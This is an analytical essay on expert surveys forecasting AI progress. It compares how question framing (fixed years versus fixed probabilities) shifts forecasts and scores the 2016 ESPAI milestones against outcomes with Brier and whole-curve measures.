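Fourteen scientists gave the same chance for all three periods, and only a few of them meant that they were certain. Taken literally, an answer of 1 in 5 for 3, 30 and 300 years means that the volcano will either erupt in the next three years or not erupt for 300 years. Scientists who answered this way seem more likely to have stopped reading the dates than to have believed this. A consistency check still passes their answers, because the chances never fall as the period gets longer.

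Many of the volcanologists' chances conflict with their dates, so they evidently did little to make the two sets of answers consistent. The gap between the sets may still be smaller than it would have been if two separate groups had given them. Fatigue, by contrast, produces careless contradictions. These should go both ways unless a ceiling prevents it, so fatigue can raise the share of inconsistent people without creating a gap in one direction. It could have contributed to the odd growth forecasts in the survey after the tournament, which came at the end of months of work and offered no reward for accuracy.

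Randomising the order would help to separate these effects. Suppose half of a group name dates first and put even odds 20 years away, while the other half give chances first and reach even odds at 40 years. The 20-year gap between these first answers measures the framing effect, as a split sample does. Each half then answers the other version. If the people who began with dates now give chances that reach 50% at 25 years, they are 15 years closer to their own earlier answer than the people who gave chances first. A survey that collected only their answers would have shown a gap of five years.

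Grace and colleagues gave each ESPAI participant a single direction because they were concerned about confusion, and the volcano survey supports that concern. Many of the volcanologists made mistakes within one format, and alternating between formats gives people more chances to misread a question. Asking both ways would also have made the survey longer. ESPAI participants gave three numbers for each of four tasks, so that part alone would have gone from 12 answers to 24. The team were already dividing topics among participants to keep the survey short.

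ESPAI could find out how many researchers would contradict themselves by asking only a sample of them both ways. If a random tenth of the 1,714 people who answered about HLMI in 2023 had also received the other version of the question, about 170 researchers would have given both sets of answers, more than twice the number in the volcano survey. The main forecast could still have used only the first set from each of them. Once they had given both sets, the survey could have shown them any conflict and asked which answer they wanted to keep.

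## Forecasts that can now be checked against events

A survey can precisely measure the gap between answers to the two ways of asking, but we need outcomes to tell which is closer to the truth. The 2016 ESPAI included questions about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker, and the ten-year mark in its fixed-years questions passed in mid-2026.

### How to score a timeline

The simplest measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event has happened by a chosen date and 0 if it hasn't. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

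A Brier score at year ten treats an event in year one and an event in year nine alike. To score the whole curve, we can average the Brier score over every date since the forecast. If C years have passed and the event happens at time T, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{C}\int_0^C \big(F(t) - \mathbf{1}[T \le t]\big)^2\, dt$$

where the term 1[T ≤ t] is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. For a milestone that is still open, the term stays at 0 throughout. The forecaster then loses points only for the probability she gave to dates that have already passed, and the rest of her curve waits for a later scoring. Without the cutoff at C, this is the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure in weather forecasting.

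Suppose an early forecaster adds 8 percentage points a year and reaches 80% after ten years, while a late forecaster adds 4 points a year and reaches 40%. An analyst scores both after ten years:

| What happened | Brier score at year 10 (early, late) | Whole-curve score (early, late) |
|---|---|---|
| Event in year 4 | 0.04, 0.36 | 0.14, 0.32 |
| Event in year 9 | 0.04, 0.36 | 0.16, 0.08 |
| No event yet | 0.64, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.05 |

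If the event happens in year nine, the forecaster who expected it early gets the better Brier score at year ten, but the one who expected it late gets the better whole-curve score, because they gave low probabilities for most of the decade, when the event had not yet happened.

A logarithmic score can also handle milestones that haven't been reached. The penalty is −ln f(T) for an event that happened at time T, where f is the slope of the cumulative curve F, and −ln(1 − F(C)) for one that hasn't happened by time C. The penalty has no upper limit, so a single respondent who ruled out something that then happened could dominate the result.

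### The 2016 milestones, scored in 2023

Levermore (2023) reviewed the 32 tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, and judged that AI had achieved ten of them. The survey called a task feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year of trying, so he subtracted a year and compared these outcomes with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because none of the dates in the fixed-years questions had arrived.

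He estimated the probability at five and a half years from the median dates, rounding down to the highest probability whose date had passed. For translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, the median dates were three years away for a 10% chance and seven for a 50% chance, so he counted the forecast as 10%. If the 10% date had not yet passed, he rounded up to 10%.

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Met by February 2023 |
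|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The average Brier score was 0.21, and Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well. When he shuffled the forecasts randomly among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts had some idea which tasks would come first. But someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI had met, would also have scored 0.21.

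He also tested whether the dates were too early or too late overall. Making every date 1.5 times later raised the score to 0.27, and making every date 1.5 times earlier raised it to 0.29. Part of the increase comes from rounding. If we apply his original rounding rule to all three versions, the shifted forecasts score 0.24 and 0.25, and the 2016 dates still do best, but by a small margin.

The judgements of which tasks have been met are uncertain. Levermore gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number met. Another version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, reports a score of 0.19, and reclassifying a single task could make that much difference. In the comments, a reader judged a school history essay by GPT-3.5 not quite good enough for a high mark. Levermore replied that GPT-4 would probably pass.

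### Do fixed years always give the later forecast?

AI Impacts reported that people "consistently" gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities by fixed years than when asked for years, and that this held for most of the tasks. Levermore doubted that the effect was consistent. He sampled ten tasks that had answers to both kinds of question for the ten-year mark, and found that asking for probabilities gave a later forecast in five, the same forecast in three and an earlier one in two.

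The full set of medians supports the survey team more than his sample does. For 24 tasks, one of the median dates falls at exactly ten years, so we can compare it directly with the median probability for ten years:

| Chance by year 10, according to the dates | Fixed years later | Same | Fixed years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 4 |

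Asking about fixed years must also have given later forecasts for five of the other eight tasks. For example, asking for dates put a 90% chance of winning at poker five and a half years away, but asking about fixed years gave only a 70% chance within ten years. Fixed years therefore gave the later forecast for at least 20 of the 32 tasks. The effect is systematic on average, but fixed years gave the earlier forecast for four tasks.

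The gap is also largest at the 90% level. For the six tasks whose 90% date was exactly ten years away, people who gave probabilities answered between 40% and 70%. At the 50% level, more than half of the comparisons show no gap or a reversed one. People in laboratory experiments give narrow forecasts when they have to supply the values themselves, and this pattern looks more like that than like a uniform delay.

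### Both directions against the same outcomes

We can also use Levermore's judgements to test the fixed-years answers if we estimate the probabilities those answers imply for five and a half years after the survey. We draw a straight line from 0% at the time of the survey to the ten-year answer. For the fixed-probabilities answers, we draw straight lines between the stated dates. Fixed years then score 0.20 and fixed probabilities 0.22. The fixed-years score is also 0.20 if we assume a constant yearly chance instead of a straight line.

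About four fifths of this small advantage comes from one task, beating the best human players at Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. Answers given as dates implied an 80% chance that AI would do this by then, while answers given as probabilities implied about 50%. Levermore judged that AI had not met this milestone. But the survey asked what a leading lab *could* do within a year, and he could check only what labs had publicly done, so leading labs may simply not have tried. If we count the task as feasible, fixed probabilities move slightly ahead, with a score of 0.198 against 0.201.

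Even with his original judgement, the difference is only 0.015, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the 32 tasks are independent, so the 2023 outcomes don't favour either direction.

### The ten-year answers come due

The forecasts for mid-2026 are further apart. Adding up the median probabilities gives about 13 tasks met by then according to fixed years, and about 18 according to fixed probabilities. (The second figure again uses straight lines, and counts any task past its 90% date as 90%.)

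At least eleven tasks count as met, namely Levermore's ten and the history essay. On those alone, fixed probabilities score 0.15 and fixed years 0.28. But a list of successes rewards whoever gave higher probabilities, so the other 21 tasks have to be included:

| Outcome of the other 21 tasks | Fixed-probabilities score | Fixed-years score |
|---|---|---|
| None met | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| All met | 0.24 | 0.40 |

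The real result lies between these extremes. Fixed probabilities will probably come out ahead if AI has met about seven of the 21 tasks, which seems likely after three more years of fast progress. Three particular tasks would be enough to put them ahead even if AI had failed at the other 18: handling phone banking as well as human staff, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, and beating the best Go players after training on no more games than those players have played. To settle the comparison, someone would have to judge each of the 21 tasks against its exact wording, as Levermore did in 2023.

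Nine of the 90% dates fell within the ten years, so AI should have met about eight of those tasks. The fixed-years answers for the same nine tasks imply about five. Levermore had already counted four as met by 2023, which left phone banking, laundry, Angry Birds, the Atari task and beating the best StarCraft players from a video of the screen. If most of these five turn out to be unmet, the 90% dates were overconfident, even if fixed probabilities score better overall.

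### Milestones from the later surveys

The later surveys repeated the 32 tasks, and the 2023 survey added seven more. Grace and colleagues published a combined forecast for each task and released the anonymised responses, but their paper doesn't report separate task results for experts asked for a year and experts asked for a probability. For tasks that also appeared in 2016, that year's medians are available separately for the two groups.

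| Milestone | Combined 2023 forecast reaches 50% | 50% date in 2016 | Chance by 2026, given in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | By 2033 | 2026 | 50% |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high mark | By 2033 | 2023 | 25% |
| Build a website that handles payments | By 2028 | not asked | not asked |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | By 2028 | not asked | not asked |
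| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | not asked | not asked |

The essay is the only case in this table where asking for a year at a fixed probability clearly produced the better forecast. People asked for a year gave a median 50% date of 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, while people asked for a probability gave only a 25% chance by 2026. For Python, the two ways of asking produced answers that agreed.

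The website and the fine-tuning task are within reach of current coding agents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the evaluation group METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 and found an "80% time horizon" of three hours and six minutes. This means the model succeeded about 80% of the time on software tasks that take people roughly that long.

The mathematics milestone has the most distant forecast in the table. The AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to "solve one without more input from humans". Solving a less famous problem would also count if it had been open for a long time.

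The phrase "without more input from humans" is more open to dispute. A proof that AI found on its own from the problem statement would meet this condition, but one in which mathematicians suggested the method or repaired the argument would not, even if AI did most of the work.

A related milestone is even harder to judge. It requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems as well. The combined 2023 forecast was 22 years. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the author first thought the prediction had failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous. Solving problems that people supply doesn't show that AI can choose good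 theorems to prove.

Some respondents may also have read the milestones more strictly than the people who score them. The 2023 questionnaire repeated every 2016 task, including those that Levermore had already counted as met. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* complained that experts in the newer survey still put several milestones five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months and at least one that AI had already met. These answers may reflect poor forecasting, or respondents may have expected more reliability than the scorers did. The gamma fit also can't represent the view that a task is already feasible, because its curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey.

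### Why early arrivals favour one direction

When events come sooner than almost everyone expected, the question that produces earlier forecasts scores better, even if neither group predicted them. In 2016, the answers of people who gave dates implied a 10% chance of publishable theorems within ten years, while people who gave probabilities said 5%. If we count that milestone as met, the Brier scores are 0.81 for dates and 0.90 for probabilities. Both groups thought success very unlikely, so the difference is weak evidence about which question works better.

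The table of recent milestones has the same problem more severely, because most of its tasks suit language models. A fair count also needs the tasks that have not yet been achieved, but for distant milestones these add little evidence for many years. The invented expert's two curves give HLMI a chance of about 5% and 3% within three years, so its absence in late 2026 is little evidence for one curve over the other.

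The outcomes are also not independent. Better language models helped AI answer questions, write essays and produce code, so several successes may count as only one piece of evidence. In 2023, Levermore found that progress had been faster than expected in text and coding but slower in games and robotics. Given that pattern, a survey with more questions about text would have made early forecasts look more accurate than one with more questions about robots.

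Even in software, progress has sometimes been slower than predicted. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the best score at 74.5%. If a survey had asked about the 85% threshold both by year and by probability, whichever question format gave the later forecast would have looked more accurate.

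Grace and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that they did not know which framing was more accurate, and their caution still fits the evidence. Neither the preprint nor the 2025 journal version reports a test of accuracy.

### A test that would be fair

A better test would use many short-range questions from fields whose surprises are largely unrelated. Forecasters could predict when a drug will win approval, a bridge will open, a rocket will fly, a bill will pass or an AI model will reach a certain benchmark score. The organisers would randomly assign each forecaster to give either probabilities for set dates or dates for set probabilities, so that every question received both kinds of answer. They would also let forecasters answer "never" and write the rules for judging each outcome before forecasting began.

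After two or three years, judges who had not seen the forecasts would decide what had happened. The organisers would then fit the same kind of curve to both sets of answers and score every question up to the same closing date, including those where nothing had happened yet. They should compare the directions within each field as well as overall, so that one fast-moving field could not determine the result. Reporting how often events came before the 50% and 90% dates would also show whether a direction scored worse because its forecasts were too early, too late or too narrow.

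Once each question has enough answers, adding questions helps more than adding forecasters. If scores varied as much between questions as they did for the 2016 tasks, the test would need about a hundred independent questions to have a good chance of detecting a Brier difference of 0.05. Detecting a difference as small as the 0.015 found for 2023 would take more than a thousand.

The AI Digest already runs a yearly survey on developments that people can check within months, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The organisers could ask half of the participants for the date when a benchmark score will pass a threshold, and the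 other half for the chance that it will do so by set dates.

Such a test would measure accuracy over months or a few years, and the bias might be different over decades. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well in the short term also forecast well in the long term. Including some questions with horizons of five and ten years would at least show whether the gap between asking by year and asking by probability changes as the horizon grows, and whether the same way of asking remains better.
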